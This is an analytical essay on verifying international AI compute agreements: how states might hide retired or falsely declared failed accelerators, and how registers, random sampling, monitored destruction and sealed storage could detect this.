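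Smaller sites are harder to find, and a state might be able to use several together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, conservatively assumes that developers will be able to train large models across separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this as one reason to track the chips themselves instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, which it adds may be hard to detect. Retired chips in storage are harder still to find because they need no electricity or cooling, so satellites and power meters can reveal a reserve only once it is running.

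### When a hidden reserve matters

As long as stocks are growing quickly, a reserve of 32,000 H100-equivalents hardly matters. It is less than 0.2% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. China had about 1.8 million on its territory by then, and at the 43% annual growth that forecasters expected for 2025, it would add another 32,000 in about two weeks. A state that wanted more computing power would do better to buy new chips.

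The same reserve can be important under a cap. If a treaty limited each state to 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100,000 hidden A100s would raise a state's real holdings by almost a third. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 50 A100s, to be in a declared and monitored facility, and the reserve would be 2,000 times that threshold.

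Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth tracking down even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right for a ban on training above a fixed size, since the same number of A100s is enough to break the ban however many newer chips exist. Their argument is weaker for a comparison of two countries' computing power.

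Better training methods could also make old chips more useful over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 100,000 A100s could train models that would take 2.7 million A100s today. The treaty they propose would restrict AI research partly to prevent such gains. If the restrictions worked, a stored chip would be no more useful in three years than it is now.

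If retired chips could return to service unnoticed, the case for dropping old chips from a register is weaker. *OHGOOD: a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for an international chip register, suggests ending or relaxing registration for chips that have become obsolete for the most advanced AI. That would save a lot of paperwork while stocks are growing, but under a freeze it would loosen or end oversight of the chips that a state could use outside the agreement.

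### Testing a declared failure rate

Suppose a state has one million accelerators, and 4% fail permanently in a year. If it declares a loss of 9%, it reports 90,000 failures when there were only 40,000, and 50,000 working chips drop out of the count.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. If each chip fails independently with probability p, the number of failures among N chips has a standard deviation of:

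√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 196

An honest state would therefore almost always lose between 39,400 and 40,600 chips. An inspector who knew the true rate was 4% could detect an exaggeration of even 1,000 chips.

Inspectors don't know the true failure rate precisely. Cluster data support a permanent loss of 0.3% to 3% a year, and 4% is reasonable for a state that can't return chips to their maker. For a million chips, that is 3,000 to 40,000 failures a year. A declaration of 90,000 would be far enough above this range to call for an explanation, but a state could declare 40,000 and stay within it even if only 10,000 chips had failed.

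| True annual loss | Declared annual loss | Working chips missing from the count after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 10,000 | 43,000 |
| 1% | 4% | 30,000 | 136,000 |
| 4% | 9% | 50,000 | 191,000 |
| 1% | 9% | 80,000 | 327,000 |

Failures also aren't always independent. If chips failed in groups of 100 because of a shared defect, the standard deviation would rise from about 200 to 2,000. With groups of 10,000 it would be 20,000, and a year with 90,000 failures would be unusual but possible. One faulty type of resistor pushed the Titan supercomputer's failure rate well above 9% a year at its peak. A declared rate of 9% could therefore be accurate, but a defect on that scale should leave thousands of cards with the same broken part.

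An agreement could also give states more reason to exaggerate chip failures. Scher and colleagues would allow production limits that leave room to replace ageing chips. If a state could buy one new chip for every failure it declared, it could falsely report 50,000 failures, buy 50,000 new chips and keep the old ones. Allowing a replacement only after inspectors had confirmed the old chip's destruction would remove that incentive.

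When a declared loss looks too high, inspectors need an agreed way to respond. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, describes the same problem in checking what chips compute. The checks deter less if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but false alarms will soon wreck the agreement if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. For declared chip losses, inspectors could start with repair records, then examine a sample of the failed parts, and finally make a site visit.

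### Records that would narrow the range

A warranty return is useful evidence because the maker also has a record of it. The maker can compare the serial numbers in the state's declaration with the units it received, and its diagnostics may show what was wrong with them. But warranties usually last three years, and NVIDIA doesn't accept restricted chips from China. So there are no return records for old chips or for states under export controls, where a false claim would matter most.

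Repair logs cover more chips, but the owner writes them. An inspector can check them against other evidence. A chip with failing memory normally produces error messages before a technician removes it, and the replacement for a burnt-out power part should appear in the orders for spares. A log in which thousands of chips failed without earlier faults or repair attempts would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove anything by itself, since some chips fail suddenly.

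Failure rates at similar sites give inspectors a figure that doesn't come from the state's own declaration. If inspectors followed 20,000 chips for a year and 4% failed, the true rate for similar chips would be between about 3.7% and 4.3%, allowing for chance alone. In a stock of a million chips, that range amounts to about 3,000 failures a year in either direction. But truly similar sites are hard to find. Even Meta's two research clusters differed threefold in how often staff swapped GPUs. Inspectors would learn more by following a random sample of chips from all of the state's own sites, without telling the owner which chips were in it.

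People who handled the chips are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways to verify an AI agreement. Both could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Retiring a large cluster involves technicians, hauliers and recyclers. Even Titan's 200 cabinets took more than three weeks to remove. Someone who unloaded 3,100 racks at a warehouse would know that the racks had not been sent for shredding. Falsifying a repair log, by contrast, might involve only a few people.

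### What a chip register should record at retirement

Several proposals would give every advanced chip an entry in a register, but they differ in what happens when the chip leaves service.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory of chip owners, which the owners would update when a chip changed hands or was damaged. Authorities would investigate large claimed losses. *OHGOOD* has a similar rule for chips that are destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen. It expects few large reports of this kind, except from very security-conscious owners such as intelligence agencies, because owners have good reason to look after valuable chips and usually sell the old ones when they upgrade.

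Those exceptions are a serious difficulty because intelligence agencies and armed forces are the owners most likely to destroy working chips and the least likely to let foreign inspectors watch. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows more automated monitoring in place of some physical access at sensitive sites. An agreement might have to require such owners to send retired chips to another site, where inspectors could examine them without entering the original building.

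Under the safest rule, which is also in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips would still count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. The register would include serial numbers and locations. States would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. This rule covers all three ways a chip can return, because retiring or breaking a chip doesn't change its entry in the register.

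Scher and colleagues write that chip sales have a fairly short-term effect because AI chips typically last only a few years. This background assumption is less convincing, since six-year-old A100s are still in use and their physical life is probably longer than that. The rule on retired chips is still sound, and it becomes more necessary the longer chips last.

Other proposals leave retirement vague or omit it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking each chip "from fabrication to data centre to destruction", with producers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers. A company that shreds its own chips transfers nothing, so destruction would need a separate reporting requirement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists serial numbers, ownership history, intended use and transfers as the contents of its register, but not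 failure or destruction.

Broader studies of verification have even less on the subject. The summary by Baker and colleagues covers hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips, but not what to do about chips that an owner reports as dead. Harack and colleagues have no section on retired or failed chips. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to count chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres, but their summary doesn't cover chips that leave for good reason. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* doesn't discuss retirement, and it suggests verifying the total number of AI chips "in use", which taken literally would exclude every working chip in a warehouse.

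Registers also depend on honest reports. *OHGOOD* would require the buyer of a used chip to confirm the sale, so that a seller couldn't invent a transfer, but there is no buyer to confirm that a chip was destroyed. The proposal also suggests a refundable deposit of, for example, 5% of a chip's price, repaid in five annual instalments to whoever owns the chip. An unclaimed instalment would alert the authorities. For a $12,500 A100, each instalment would be $125, which is little compared with a resale price in the thousands. Repayments would also end after five years, around the time many owners start to retire their chips. A deposit repaid only when inspectors certify the chip's destruction would suit retirement better.

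A register can't show what happened to chips before it was created. An owner that shredded 50,000 chips three years before then may have only a certificate listing the weight of the scrap. Inspectors would have to compare sales records with the state's first declaration and judge whether earlier retirements could plausibly explain the difference. For years afterwards, this difference could be larger than any later reporting errors.

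### Keeping failed parts for random checks

Inspectors could check declared failures directly if owners had to keep the failed chips. They would pick serial numbers at random from the list of failures, ask the owner to produce those chips, and test them.

A small sample is enough to catch a large exaggeration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts a formula from Shavit. If a share s of the items on a list is false, the number that inspectors must examine to find at least one with probability p is:

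number to examine = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − s)

In the example of the state that declares 90,000 failures instead of 40,000, 56% of the list is false.

| Share of declared failures that are false | Examine for a 90% chance of detection | Examine for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 3 chips | 6 chips |
| 10% | 22 chips | 44 chips |
| 1% | 230 chips | 459 chips |
| 0.1% | 2,302 chips | 4,603 chips |

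By examining six chips, inspectors would therefore almost certainly expose a lie that the failure statistics could only make look suspicious. The number they need to examine depends on the share of false entries, not on the length of the list, so the method also works for very large stocks. Baker calculates that with 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors would need to examine only 58,000 a year for a 90% chance of finding a violation involving 100,000 chips.

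Testing each chip is harder than sampling. A chip that doesn't start may have a working package but a burnt-out power regulator, and some faults appear only under load. Inspectors would need equipment that could test the package separately, or help from the maker. They would also need to confirm that the chip was the one on the list. *OHGOOD* calls for identifiers that are hard to remove or forge, but acknowledges that a register would have to start with the weaker serial numbers that chips have now.

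Keeping every failed chip also makes repairs harder. An owner without access to new parts would want to strip dead boards for spares, but the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits salvage unless the technical body authorises it. A treaty could let owners take fans, connectors and power parts as long as they kept the package containing the logic die and memory. Inspectors could still use the package to check whether the stock had lost a chip. For chips returned under warranty, a receipt from the maker could replace the package.

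Random checks can also confirm that retired chips are still in their warehouse. If an owner had secretly removed 10,000 of 100,000 stored A100s, checking 22 would give a 90% chance of finding one missing. If it had removed only 51, just over the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to check about 4,500 for the same chance. Baker suggests a minimum time in storage between arrival and departure, so that an owner can't always claim that the requested chips left the day before. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology. But inspectors can sample only from a list, so a chip that left the register after a false report of destruction would never be selected.

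### Watching chips being destroyed

Certified destruction is the only check that permanently rules out a chip's return to service. To guard against owners who falsely report that chips have been melted down, Baker describes designated "elimination facilities", where inspectors would watch the destruction and unattended cameras would monitor the site at other times. In arms control, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities.

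Destroying retired chips looks manageable. If a state with a million chips lost 4% a year, it would have to destroy about 110 a day, which one or two sites could handle. Retiring a whole generation would be a larger job, but the owner could store the chips until a site could destroy them.

An inspector who watches a board being shredded can't tell from that alone whether it was the board listed on the certificate or whether it ever had a working chip on it. Inspectors would therefore have to check the boards' identities and test a sample before destruction. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the approved destruction methods to an annex, which would have to require destroying the logic die, because a repair shop may be able to move a surviving package to another board.

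Destruction also wastes useful equipment, and owners of chips that still have resale value would have good reason to resist a rule that made shredding the only way to remove a chip from the register. Resale to another registered owner avoids the waste and keeps the chip in the count.

Baker suggests requiring owners to store chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to monitored destruction. The storage period might have to last ten years or more, because stored chips avoid most of the heat and electrical stress that wear out running ones, and even obsolete chips can be used to exceed a fixed limit on training. Inspectors would have to monitor the warehouse throughout.

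### Sealed storage

Sealing retired chips in a monitored warehouse preserves their value and lets the state use them again if the rules change. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body couldn't verify, and inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that they stayed off.

Inspectors can easily confirm that stored chips aren't running because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to work. To confirm that no chips have left the building, inspectors need seals, cameras and regular counts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place, according to Scher and colleagues. AMC Insights (2026) finds that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much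 as states that inspect each other directly.

Cankaya thinks seals and cameras help but doubts they will soon give full assurance against a highly capable state. He would add physical monitoring, with guards of varied backgrounds if necessary. The agreement could also rely on random counts of chips stored in a warehouse, since a broken seal matters less if inspectors can show that every chip is still there.

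Sealed storage can't stop a state that openly leaves the agreement. The state could expel the inspectors, remove the seals and reconnect the chips. Other states would know at once, but they might have little time to respond if the servers were still intact. Storing the chips apart from their servers would slow a restart, and destroying the chips would prevent one.

### Destroying a share of the stock

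A simpler agreement would have each state destroy a fixed share of its accelerators. Inspectors can check destruction far more easily than they can check what a running chip computes. But the result depends heavily on the opening count, which would be too low if a state had falsely reported chips as failed.

A small error in the opening count matters more when the cut is deeper. Suppose a state has one million working chips but has reported 50,000 of them as failed, so its official stock is 950,000. If it destroys half of the official stock, 475,000 chips remain on paper and 525,000 in reality, an excess of 11%. If it destroys 90%, 95,000 remain on paper and 145,000 in reality, an excess of 53%.

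The choice of chips matters too. A state with 100,000 each of V100s, A100s and H100s could destroy half its chips but lose only a fifth of its computing power by shredding all the V100s and half the A100s. It could also fill part of its quota with dead chips and keep an equal number of working ones. The agreement should therefore set the share to be destroyed in H100-equivalents and count only working chips, which means testing a sample before the rest are shredded.
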